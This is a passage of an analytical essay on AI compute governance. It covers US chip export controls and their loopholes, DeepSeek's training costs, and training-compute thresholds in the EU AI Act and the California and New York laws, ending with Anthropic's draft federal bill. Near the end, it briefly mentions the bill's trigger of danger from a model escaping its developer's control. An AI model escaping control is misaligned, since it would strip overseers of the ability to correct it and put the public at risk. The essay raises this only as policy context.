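The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), published that October, closed this gap by dropping the link test, so any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more needed a licence. It also added a test of performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A chip with a TPP as low as 1,600 needed a licence if its performance density was 5.92 or higher.

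The density test addresses an obvious way around the TPP limit, which is to split a chip into smaller ones. If a company cut the H100 design into four, each chip would have a TPP of about 3,960, below the limit, and a customer could buy four times as many. But each would also have a quarter of the area, so its density would stay at about 19 and it would still need a licence.

| Chip | TPP | Link speed (GB/s) | Density | 2022 rule | 2023 rule |
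|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | Licence | Licence |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | No licence | Licence |
| H100 | 15,824 | 900 | 19.4 | Licence | Licence |
| H800 | 15,824 | 400 | 19.4 | No licence | Licence |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | No licence | No licence |

Nvidia responded with the H20, which is as large as an H100 but has about 15% of its TPP. The 2023 rule also required sellers to notify the government before exporting chips in a lower band, which began at a TPP of 2,400, or 1,600 for chips with a density of at least 3.2. The H20 falls just below both the 2,400 TPP limit and the 3.2 density limit. In December 2023, Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, warned that if a company redesigned a chip to get around a particular limit and still allow AI work, she would control it the next day. The H20 stayed on sale without a licence until April 2025.

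The tests also leave out memory speed, which often limits how quickly a chip can run a finished model. The H20's memory delivers data faster than the H100's. A Chinese company would struggle to train a frontier model on H20s but could serve one to customers quite well.

### From denying chips to a widening gap

By 2026, supporters of the controls were stating the forecasting premise openly. *Beyond Chips*, from the Washington think tank American Action Forum, treats access to compute as a key determinant of the pace and scale of AI progress. Other supporters expected compute to decide the contest with China, because frontier AI increasingly benefits from scale. By mid-2026, Nvidia's leading chips were five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best, and published roadmaps suggested the gap could reach 17-fold by 2027.

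If each generation of models needs several times more compute than the last, a country with a limited supply of chips falls further behind every year. To see how far, let the leading country's training compute grow by a factor of $g$ each year and the restricted country's by a smaller factor $r$, and let algorithms improve by a factor of $a$ for both. If they start level, then after $t$ years the restricted country can train what the leader could train some time earlier, and the delay is

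$$\text{delay} = t \times \frac{\ln(g/r)}{\ln(g \times a)}$$

If the leader's compute grew at $g = 5$, the rate Epoch AI measures for leading language models, and controls held the restricted country to $r = 3$, the leader would use 7.7 times as much compute after four years. The restricted country would then be about 15 months behind if there were no algorithmic progress. It would be about nine months behind if algorithms improved 2.7-fold a year, as estimated by Ho's team, and everyone shared the new methods.

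Even a large disadvantage in compute puts a country only months behind, because frontier compute and algorithms improve so fast. The delay does grow, by two to three months a year in this example. It would disappoint officials who want to prevent China from ever having a given capability, but it might help those who want time to prepare for it.

The calculation holds only if larger runs keep producing better models. It also depends on Chinese companies being unable to make up the shortfall by smuggling chips, renting them abroad or buying them from Huawei. Nor can they be able to get the capability without the compute, by stealing a model's weights, downloading a free model of equal quality or training on a stronger model's answers. Finally, a lead of a few months is worth something only if the leading country uses it.

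Most of these assumptions don't depend on biological anchors or any other estimate of the compute needed for transformative AI, though a nine-month lead seems far more valuable to someone who believes such AI is close. The military case requires even fewer assumptions, since a weapons laboratory is worse off without fast computers whether or not language models keep improving.

### The diffusion rule and its $10^{26}$ line

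In January 2025, its last week in office, the Biden administration published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. It extended license requirements for advanced chips to the whole world, with exceptions for trusted buyers. According to *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, a summary by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the Bureau of Industry and Security wanted to keep advanced AI from malicious actors while giving countries that accepted security conditions access to the best models and to the large clusters of chips needed to train them.

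Officials sorted countries into three groups. Eighteen close allies could buy chips more or less freely, while China and other arms-embargoed countries could buy none. Each of the remaining countries, which made up most of the world, could import the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s through 2027, with more available under special arrangements. The cap would not have ruled out a frontier training run, but a country would have had to put its whole allowance into one project. At the speed Meta achieved on its H100s, 50,000 of them working together would reach $10^{26}$ FLOP in about two months.

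The rule also required a licence to export the weights of a closed model, one whose weights the developer keeps private, if training it had used more than $10^{26}$ FLOP. The 2023 executive order had used the same threshold for domestic reporting. Earlier American export controls on AI had measured the speed of chips and computers, so this is the clearest point at which the forecasters' unit, the total computation used in training, entered export law.

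BIS exempted models with published weights because licensing can't restrict a file that anyone can download. It also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open one, whatever their training compute, because a more powerful model was already available to download. Officials therefore used training compute as a first filter, much as Heim and Koessler had advised.

The control on weights never had any practical effect. Most of the requirements were due to begin on 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it, calling it too complex and bureaucratic and a burden on American innovation. The rule remained in the regulations until November 2026, when BIS formally removed it, including the control on weights (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026).

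### DeepSeek's V3 and R1

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released the language model V3 in December 2024 and R1, a reasoning model built on V3, in January 2025. Both were free to download, and R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on many tests of mathematics and coding. On 27 January, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value, largely because investors wondered whether developers still needed so many chips.

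DeepSeek reported training V3 on 2,048 H800s for 2.788 million chip-hours, or about 57 days. It priced these at $2 an hour, for a total of $5.6 million. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token, and it was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Its training therefore took about $6 \times 3.7 \times 10^{10} \times 1.48 \times 10^{13}$, or $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. That is about a twelfth of the compute used to train Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta had released five months earlier. DeepSeek later reported that turning V3 into R1 cost another $294,000 on 512 H800s.

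The $5.6 million is the rental value of one successful run. DeepSeek noted that the figure leaves out earlier research and experiments on architecture, algorithms and data. It also leaves out salaries and the purchase of the chips. Buying 2,048 H100s would cost about $64 million at the 2025 price of roughly $31,000 each. The run would have cost $15.6 million at the $5.60 an hour that Sastry and colleagues had assumed for renting an H100. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation, though outsiders could not confirm this.

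Critics of the controls concluded that they had failed or even backfired. DeepSeek's engineers had to work around the H800's slow links, and reserved 20 of each chip's 132 processing units to handle traffic between chips. This looks like the effect Hwang warned of in 2018, that a government restricting chips could push people to find methods that need fewer of them.

Defenders replied that the controls had barely taken effect. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, which the first rule allowed companies to sell to China until October 2023. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, had told an interviewer in 2024 that his problem was the embargo on advanced chips, not money. Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued in January 2025 that V3 roughly matched American models seven to ten months older, at a cost in line with the usual fall in prices. He thought the controls mattered more than before, because American companies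 could use the same efficient methods on far more chips.

The compute figures mostly support Amodei on cost. GPT-4 took about $2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP and came out 21 months before DeepSeek's V3, which matched or beat it with a sixth of the compute. At the 2.7-fold yearly improvement that Ho's team estimated, the compute needed should fall 5.7-fold in 21 months. V3 was better than the original GPT-4, so DeepSeek was somewhat ahead of the trend but had not broken it. The same calculation suggests chip controls were unlikely to keep China from GPT-4-class models for long.

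A third reading is that DeepSeek got the capability from American models. At a House hearing in June 2025, a lawmaker charged that DeepSeek had advanced by distilling American models, or training on their answers (U.S. Congress, 2025). If so, part of the compute behind R1 was American and is missing from DeepSeek's count, though it is unclear how much. DeepSeek's own engineering was real in either case.

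V3 shows that the 2022 link test was too weak, but it shows little about the stricter rule that followed. Later Chinese models are a fairer test of that rule, but their results are harder to interpret. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 with open weights. *Dario Amodei Says He's Not Against Open Models* (2026), a Gizmodo story, reports that K3 ranked above most models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and that Anthropic had accused Moonshot and other Chinese companies of illicitly extracting abilities from its models. Observers cannot tell from the finished model alone whether Moonshot had more chips than the controls intended, needed fewer, or learned from another company's models.

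### The H200 sales

While this argument continued, the Trump administration first tightened the controls and then loosened them. In April 2025 it told Nvidia that H20s for China needed a licence. It relented in July, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from those sales. In December the administration agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the H200 in return for 25% of the revenue, as The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* reports.

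The H200 has more memory than the H100 but the same processing speed, so its TPP is about 15,800, more than three times the 2022 limit and almost seven times the H20's. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial for the H200 and similar chips with case-by-case review. Among other conditions, shipments of a chip to China could not exceed half the volume that its maker shipped to American customers, and buyers had to check who was using the chips remotely.

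Supporters of these sales forecast that the country whose chips and software the rest of the world builds on will win the AI race. They therefore count every chip that Huawei sells in Nvidia's place as a loss for the United States, and they think market share matters more than a widening gap in training compute.

By 11 May 2026, the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, according to licensing records that a House committee chair released in November (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). If all of them had been H200s running together at the efficiency Meta achieved, they could have matched Grok 4's estimated training compute of $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP in about 16 days. Nobody would build such a cluster, but the approvals were large enough to matter to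 frontier training.

None of the approved chips had shipped by that date. China was an obstacle as well as the American government, having both approved and restricted imports of the same chips, according to Lawfare, a site on national security law. Some H200s reached China later. A blacklisted university with close ties to the Chinese army bought some in October, according to a Reuters report cited in The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback*. Nvidia has since stopped shipping H200s to China. It still earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips there in the three months to October, according to Eastland's Bloomberg report of 4 December, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*.

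Smuggling adds an unknown amount to China's computing power. The best-known case concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company that bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips. American investigators began looking into it in 2024, suspecting that it had passed some of them to China, and the Commerce Department blacklisted it on 23 November 2026. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. On 1 December Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, conceded under oath that some of the company's chips had ended up in China, but said it had never sold any to a customer it expected to divert them.

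### Renting chips abroad

For years, Chinese companies could train models on restricted chips without importing them, by renting time on chips in Malaysia or Singapore. This was possible because export law covers the movement of goods, and renting time on a chip does not move it. BIS began to close this gap with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026.

The new rule requires exporters to get a licence to supply chips to any data centre that provides Chinese-owned companies with more than 12 million TPP in total. Operators cannot avoid this by splitting the work between linked sites. Exporters must also find out whether the operator checks who owns its customers, and if the operator won't tell them, BIS presumes that the exporter knows of a violation. Holland & Knight explains that the rule can also cover a non-Chinese customer that is training advanced models for a Chinese company. These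 requirements are an export-control version of the know-your-customer checks that Sastry and colleagues had proposed for cloud companies.

The limit equals about 760 H100s. At the speed Meta got from each chip, that many would take more than ten years to perform $10^{26}$ FLOP, so a company could not train a frontier model within the limit. But the final training run of DeepSeek's V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours on chips with the same peak speed, which 760 of them could complete in about five months. The limit therefore keeps Chinese companies from renting the largest clusters but not from repeating what DeepSeek did in 2024. It also restricts only speed, so a customer can exceed any given total by running the chips for longer.

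### The bills of 2026

Three bills would put much of this into law. On 4 December, Eastland reported that congressional leaders had agreed to attach all three to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. Congress had not yet voted on the final text.

- The AI Overwatch Act would stop Nvidia and its competitors from selling China chips of the Blackwell generation, one step above the H200, for at least 18 months. It would also give Congress more say over licences for advanced chips and restrict remote access. Its sponsors had first proposed a two-year ban, and a draft that circulated in November would have made the ban permanent.
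- The MATCH Act concerns the machines that make chips. American officials would negotiate with allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to restrict sales to China, and the government would then impose American controls on their companies if the talks failed. Negotiators softened one part, so that companies like ASML would need permission to service restricted machines already in China instead of facing a ban.
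- The Chip Security Act would require a way of tracking the location or inventory of advanced chips sent abroad.

Industry groups have called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible. On 30 November, however, Nvidia announced that it would require some overseas cloud customers to install software that can report where its processors are. Shavit's scheme for verifying training runs depends on a reliable directory of who owns which chip. A tracking law would supply that directory, one of the pieces the scheme still lacks, although the law's sponsors want it to catch smugglers.

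The bills advanced largely because of a scandal. In late October *The New York Times* reported that American intelligence officials believed a former Megaspeed executive close to Huang was working for China, which Beijing denies. Lau and colleagues trace the bipartisan push for the bills to this affair and to Trump's intervention to get Huang reinstated after he resigned. The measures had been in preparation for months, and the Senate had already put them into its version of the defence bill, but it is hard to argue that new evidence about training compute changed any votes.

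The forecasting argument came from Amodei, co-author of the 2018 compute study and an adviser on Cotra's report, who endorsed all three bills on 30 November. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026) proposed laws to slow frontier development, including a wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer could use a new model to improve its successors. The National quotes him as saying that careful regulation at home and strong export controls abroad would give the country "the best of both worlds". He wanted controls on chips, chipmaking equipment and remote access. He also called for better protection of model weights and a crackdown on distillation, which amounts to admitting that chip controls alone cannot hold the lead.

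Amodei argues that a larger lead over China would give American companies room to develop their models more carefully, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Anthropic would also gain commercially from weaker Chinese competitors, and it had become a publicly traded company two weeks earlier. This financial interest is a reason to check his argument, though it does not make the argument wrong.

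Opponents think the controls create the competitor they are meant to hold back. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman compares the bills with a 1998 law he voted for, which put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by selling satellites with no American parts. He points out that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier.

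The Foundation for American Innovation's *The MATCH Act Is the Missing Piece*, which supports the controls, estimates that Huawei's output of its newest chip this year will be less than 1% of American-designed chip production, adjusted for quality. Both sets of figures can be right, because Huawei is growing quickly from a low base. It would probably have had fewer customers at home if Nvidia had been free to sell there. The satellite comparison is weaker than it looks, because several countries could already build good satellites in 1998, while China still depends on foreign machines to make advanced chips. The MATCH Act would exploit that dependence, which China has a strong reason to end.

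Even if the controls work, Amodei's plan might use up the lead quickly. In the worked example above, the controls add two to three months of delay each year. A wait of 60 to 90 days would use up about one year's gain if it delayed American development by its full length, and developers would have to wait again with every new generation of models.

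## 2023 to 2026: training-compute thresholds in law

Export controls limit who can buy American chips, but they place no duties on a company training a model in San Francisco or Paris with chips it already has. To regulate those companies, officials and legislators in the United States and Europe wrote rules that apply when a training run passes a set number of FLOP. Depending on the law, the developer must then notify a government, test the model or publish its safety plans. The diffusion rule took its $10^{26}$ threshold from the earliest of these measures, President Biden's executive order of October 2023.

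| Measure | Line (training FLOP) | Main duties above the line | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (US) | $10^{26}$; $10^{23}$ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Tell the government about training plans, security of the weights and test results | President Trump revoked it, January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | $10^{25}$ | Notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents | Duties apply since August 2025 |
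| SB 1047 (California) | $10^{26}$ and a cost above $100 million | Safety testing, outside audits, ability to shut the model down | Governor Newsom vetoed it, September 2024 |
| SB 53 (California) | $10^{26}$; further duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Publish transparency reports and safety frameworks, report incidents | In force since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act (New York) | $10^{26}$ | Publish a safety framework, report incidents | Takes effect January 2027 |
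| SB 315 (Illinois) | Framework similar to California's | Publish a safety framework, report incidents | Enacted by October 2026 |

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than $10^{25}$ FLOP poses systemic risk, meaning that its capabilities could cause large-scale harm. The provider can argue otherwise, and the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

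California's SB 53 requires anyone who trains or starts training a model above $10^{26}$ FLOP to publish a transparency report, according to the National Law Review. They must also report safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone could die or suffer serious injury. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risk. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, credits SB 53 with inspiring the New York and Illinois laws. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting as common to all three laws. New York, however, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*.

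### Where the numbers came from

None of these thresholds is close to any of Cotra's estimates, which suggests that biological anchors did not influence the choice. The two main legal thresholds fall between her raw estimate for a human lifetime, $10^{24}$ FLOP, and her adjusted median of $10^{28}$, and her other anchors are all much higher.

In answers published in December 2023, after negotiators had agreed on the Act, the European Commission justified its threshold of $10^{25}$ FLOP by writing that it captured the most advanced models of the time, OpenAI's GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. It added that nobody yet understood the capabilities of such models well enough. Training GPT-4 had taken about $2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, about twice the threshold.

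The White House gave less explanation for its threshold, but its earlier dealings with the industry suggest it used a similar method. In July 2023 it had persuaded seven AI companies to make voluntary safety commitments about models more powerful than any already released, including GPT-4. Three months later the executive order set its threshold at $10^{26}$ FLOP, about five times GPT-4's compute. A company can calculate in advance whether a training run will exceed that threshold, but not whether the resulting model will be more powerful than GPT-4.

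The order's threshold was also provisional. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, note that the order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to define which models companies had to report, and that $10^{26}$ applied only until it did. By their count, around 20 models had exceeded the European threshold by the end of 2024, and no known model had exceeded the American one. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

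The order's third threshold, $10^{23}$ operations, applied to models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA and proteins. Such models could help someone design a pathogen. Unlike a biological anchor, the threshold was not based on the brain. Officials set it a thousand times lower than the general threshold because these models are much smaller. Epoch AI estimated that one existing protein model, xTrimoPGLM-100B, had already used about six times as much compute.

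The thresholds were based on the training compute of the models of the day, rounded to a power of ten. Officials still relied on a forecast when they set the $10^{26}$ line, because a reporting line above every existing model is pointless unless someone is about to train a bigger one. But the forecast covered only the next year or two, and published trends in training compute were enough to support it. It did not depend on any view of when transformative AI would arrive. Buchanan was in the White House at the time and believed computing power was central to AI, so he may have influenced the choice of compute as the unit. That influence would have come from the AI triad rather than from Cotra's work.

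### A filter for deciding which models to examine

A number chosen this way can't mark the point where models become dangerous. Heim and Koessler instead defended thresholds in 2024 as an inexpensive way for regulators, who cannot test every model, to decide which ones deserve attention. Training compute suits this purpose because a developer can estimate it before training begins, and a cloud company can check it without seeing the developer's code. Evading the threshold is also hard, since cutting compute usually makes a model less capable and therefore less risky. And because large training runs are expensive, the threshold leaves out small developers without a special exemption.

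They accepted that other measures track risk better, but those measures are available too late. Nobody can test a model's capabilities until it exists, or count its users until the developer releases it. So they proposed using compute to identify the models to examine, then using evaluations of those models to help decide which safeguards their developers need. A regulator could impose some precautions as soon as a model crossed the compute threshold, provided the developer could drop them if they proved unnecessary. Most rules on AI would not depend on compute.

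By this standard the executive order and the AI Act use compute more or less as they should. Both require developers to notify, evaluate and report, and neither bans a model for its size.

The computer scientist Sara Hooker had questioned whether compute was a good enough proxy for risk, and expected thresholds to become obsolete quickly. Heim and Koessler thought she had overlooked the thresholds' purpose, which was to select models for closer review. That answers part of her criticism, but missing a dangerous model is more serious than flagging a harmless one, because flagging a harmless model only leads to some unnecessary tests, whereas the regulator never examines a dangerous model that stays below the threshold. Heim and Koessler relied on other laws, such as rules for particular products or fields, to deal with some of the dangerous small models.

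California's governor, Gavin Newsom, made a related objection when he vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. The bill would have covered models trained with more than $10^{26}$ FLOP at a cost above $100 million. Newsom wrote that the key question was whether to regulate by cost and computation or "evaluate the system's actual risks regardless of these factors". Jackson (2025), in *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms,' Experts Say*, writes that Newsom objected to the bill because it targeted all large models instead of high-risk models of every size.

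The complaint has some merit against SB 1047 because the bill attached heavy obligations directly to the compute threshold. Developers would have needed outside audits and a way to shut their models down, and would have faced clearer legal liability for harm, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The bill also put duties on companies that rent out computing power. The complaint is weaker against a threshold that only triggers reporting. But Newsom's alternative of evaluating models' actual risks would still require the state to decide which models to evaluate.

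He asked a group of experts to propose something better. One of its leaders was Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist and prominent opponent of SB 1047, according to TIME's *California AI Policy Report Warns of 'Irreversible Harms'*. The group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. According to Mondaq's *California AI Policy Report Outlines Proposed Comprehensive Regulatory Framework*, the experts wanted thresholds that officials could update and that also considered a model's scores on capability tests, its number of commercial users and its level of risk. They also noted that some newer models give better answers by computing for longer when someone uses them, which a count of training compute does not capture.

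SB 53, which Newsom signed that September, uses the same $10^{26}$ line as the bill he had vetoed but changes the consequences of crossing it. It is mostly a transparency law. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) recorded that legislators had dropped mandatory audits and raised the revenue threshold for large developers to answer opponents. Revenue, the second factor they added, is an even weaker indicator than compute of what a model can do, but it addresses a different objection, that safety rules will crush small companies.

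Legislators seem to have known about the gap. They wrote in their findings, reproduced in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025), that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier might one day pose significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation.

### What goes into the total

A legal threshold also needs a rule about which computation counts. The executive order left it unclear whether fine-tuning counted. Heim and Koessler had recommended counting only pretraining, but the European and Californian rules are broader. SB 53 includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes to an earlier model. A developer that uses $7 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP for pretraining and $4 \times 10^{25}$ for reinforcement learning therefore has a total of $1.1 \times 10^{26}$ and comes under the Californian law. If only pretraining counted, it would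 be below the threshold.

Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, training compute includes the compute used to generate synthetic training data, unless that data is publicly available. Developers may use any reasonable estimation method if they believe the result is accurate to within 30%. A company that reports $9 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP could therefore have used about $1.2 \times 10^{25}$, which is above the $10^{25}$ threshold. The 30% margin is much stricter than the factor of two or three that Amodei and Hernandez aimed for as outsiders in 2018. A company has two weeks to notify the Commission once it knows it will cross the threshold, which can be before training starts.

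The guidelines also set a lower threshold of $10^{23}$ FLOP. Above it, the Commission will generally treat a model that can produce language, or turn text into images or video, as a general-purpose model, and its provider must meet basic duties such as documenting it. The Commission based this threshold on a parameter count rather than an estimate of the brain's computation, describing $10^{23}$ FLOP as roughly what developers use to train a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data. The usual formula, six FLOP per parameter per token, gives about that figure for 17 trillion tokens, since $6 \times 10^{9} \times 1.7 \times 10^{13} \approx 10^{23}$.

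Under the guidelines, a company that modifies another company's general-purpose model becomes responsible for it as a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third is about $1.3 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP. If the company cannot find out how much compute the original took, it uses a third of the relevant threshold instead, which is about $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and $3.3 \times 10^{22}$ for others. Under a similar provision in SB 1047, fine-tuning a covered model with at least $3 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, at a cost above $10 million, would have created a new covered model.

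The one-third threshold can miss large improvements in capability. DeepSeek spent $294,000 on turning V3 into R1, enough for about 147,000 chip-hours at $2 an hour. At the speed Meta got from similar chips, that is about $2 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, or 6% of the compute for V3. An outside company that had downloaded V3 and made the same improvement would not have become R1's provider under the rule, although R1 was far better than V3 at mathematics and coding.

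### Ways around the line

Pistillo and Villalobos examined four techniques that could give a developer a more capable model without crossing a threshold. The simplest is to heavily fine-tune a model just below the threshold, instead of training a better one from scratch and crossing it. They found that fine-tuning produced a significant gain in general performance, of about 2%, once it used 14.4% of the original training compute. They therefore proposed that the American rule count fine-tuning above 15% of that compute. California's law goes further and counts all fine-tuning.

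Another technique is to reuse an existing model. Distillation gives a new model much of a stronger one's ability for less compute. Related methods from reinforcement learning let a new model learn partly from an older one, or start from the older one's work. Pistillo and Villalobos suggested that regulators account for a saving of up to about tenfold when they calculate such a model's compute. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 instead counted a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model itself if the distillation cost more than $5 million in compute.

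A developer can also add parameters to a trained model and continue training it. Pistillo and Villalobos estimated that this saves 20% to 76% of the compute needed to train the larger model from scratch, and they wanted regulators to adjust for it as well.

The last technique is to use more compute when running the model. A model can generate many answers and choose the best, or reason for longer before it replies. By one estimate, using 100 to 1,000 times the usual inference compute could reduce the training compute needed about 100-fold. A model trained with $10^{24}$ FLOP could then match one trained with $10^{26}$, at least on some tasks, if its users paid for the extra computation. Its training compute would be far below both the European and American thresholds.

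Pistillo and Villalobos recommended counting inference compute too, but this is much harder than counting fine-tuning. After training, developers choose how much compute to use on each answer, and users who download a model can choose for themselves. A regulator that counted inference would lose the main advantage Heim and Koessler claimed for compute, which is that developers can calculate it before the model exists. The multipliers are also rough, because Pistillo and Villalobos took them from experiments that other researchers had designed for different purposes.

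It is unclear how many developers would use these techniques to avoid regulation, and they would use nearly all of them anyway to save money. The legal scholar Sandra Wachter argued that the European threshold encourages companies to keep models just under it without making them less dangerous. Heim and Koessler considered better algorithms a form of gradual progress, not evasion. The distinction matters if a court is deciding whether a company acted in bad faith, but it doesn't change how many capable models the regulator misses.

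### Whether the line should rise or fall

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), by Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning, forecasts that 103 to 306 models will exceed the existing $10^{25}$ FLOP threshold by the end of 2028, and that 45 to 148 will exceed the $10^{26}$ threshold (both 90% intervals). Each year would add more models than the one before. A relative threshold, covering only models within a factor of ten of the largest training run to date, would cover 14 to 16 models a year in the median forecast.

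Officials who want to supervise only a handful of leading developers will conclude that a compute threshold should rise, while those worried about a particular capability will conclude that it should fall, because better algorithms let developers reach that capability with less compute. Heim and Koessler saw reasons for both. They would raise the threshold if models above it proved harmless or if cheaper compute brought in too many small developers. They would lower it as algorithms improved, and they thought the choice also depended on how many people wanted to misuse AI and how well society could defend itself.

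The choice makes an enormous difference. Let $T_0$ be the original line, $a$ the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency and $g$ the yearly growth in the largest runs. After $t$ years, the line that still covers models of the same ability and the line that keeps its original position relative to the frontier are

$$T_{\text{ability}} = \frac{T_0}{a^{t}} \qquad \text{and} \qquad T_{\text{frontier}} = T_0 \times g^{t}$$

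The EU agreed on a threshold of $10^{25}$ FLOP in December 2023. Ho's team estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves 2.7-fold a year, and Epoch AI estimated that training compute grows fivefold a year. At those rates, by December 2026 a threshold tracking a fixed level of capability would fall to $5 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, while one tracking the largest training runs would rise to $1.25 \times 10^{27}$, about 2,500 times higher. An unchanged threshold of $10^{25}$ covers far more companies than it did at first, and the models just below it are more capable.

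Lawmakers have given officials different amounts of freedom to update these thresholds. The European Commission can change the $10^{25}$ threshold on its own through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, and can add benchmarks or other indicators. Under SB 1047, a California agency would have issued regulations every year from 2027 to update the definition of a covered model, according to the bill's text on LegiPlex. A July 2025 version of SB 53 would have let the state's attorney general update the definition of a large developer, according to the same Assembly committee's analysis. Under the final version of SB 53, a state department only reviews the definitions each year from 2027 and recommends changes to the legislature.

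An earlier draft of SB 1047, from May 2024, covered any model trained with enough compute that one could reasonably expect it to match the performance, on common benchmarks, of a model trained with $10^{26}$ FLOP in 2024. This definition was based on effective compute, so the threshold would have fallen as efficiency improved. With efficiency rising 2.7-fold a year, it would have covered models of about $1.4 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP by 2026. The drawback is that a developer would have had to predict its model's performance, and a court might have had to decide whether the prediction was reasonable. The legislature replaced the definition with a fixed number.

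### Anthropic's draft bill and the objection from David Sacks

Anthropic published a policy proposal in June 2026 and shared a draft bill based on it with a small number of congressional offices that autumn. The draft leaked in October. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the June proposal covered a company only if it had carried out a very large training run and also passed one of two money tests, which were yearly AI revenue above $500 million or yearly AI research spending above $1 billion. The draft bill set the training-compute threshold at $10^{25}$ FLOP. Covered developers would have to test their models, publish safety plans and submit to regular review by outside evaluators.

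David Sacks, until recently the Trump administration's AI adviser, attacked the compute threshold, writing in October that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). He returned to the subject on 30 November, after Amodei had again called for federal legislation. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) puts leading models at about $10^{27}$ FLOP, a hundred times the proposed threshold. Sacks argued that rich laboratories could absorb compliance costs more easily than smaller rivals, so the rules would favour companies like Anthropic.

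He is right that $10^{25}$ FLOP is no longer near the frontier. Even Epoch AI's more cautious figure for the largest known run, $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, is 50 times higher. Many start-ups can also afford a run of $10^{25}$ FLOP. At the speed Meta achieved, it takes about 7 million H100-hours, which would cost about $14 million at $2 an hour.

But a start-up with a $14 million training run would be exempt under the June proposal even if it crossed the compute threshold, because it would be nowhere near $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in research spending. The limit to large companies comes almost entirely from these money tests, while the compute threshold mainly excludes large companies that use AI without training big models. Sacks's word "eventually" may refer to start-ups that grow, or to a later Congress or regulator lowering the limits. Fixed money thresholds, like fixed compute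 thresholds, cover more companies as an industry grows.

The choice of $10^{25}$ seems less strange when compared with the abandoned definition in SB 1047. A model trained with $10^{25}$ FLOP in 2026 is roughly as capable as one trained with $7 \times 10^{25}$ in 2024, so a federal threshold of $10^{25}$ is not much stricter than California's original threshold was when legislators wrote it. Sacks compares the number with frontier models, but someone worried about a fixed level of danger would compare it with what a model trained with that much compute can do.

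A well-funded laboratory might train a frontier model for years before it has anything to sell. Under SB 53, it would have to report incidents, but without the revenue to count as a large developer, it would not have to publish a safety framework. Anthropic's alternative test of $1 billion in research spending would cover it.

Safety advocates disliked the same draft for nearly the opposite reason, objecting that the government would have to show too much danger before it could act. *Anthropic's AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (Mother Jones, 2026) reports that the government could block a model only if it could foresee an imminent danger of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of damage above $1 billion. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could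 act, by asking a federal judge in Washington, and the bill would override some state laws. Baker Botts noted that none of the incidents AI companies had recently disclosed had caused harm on this scale.

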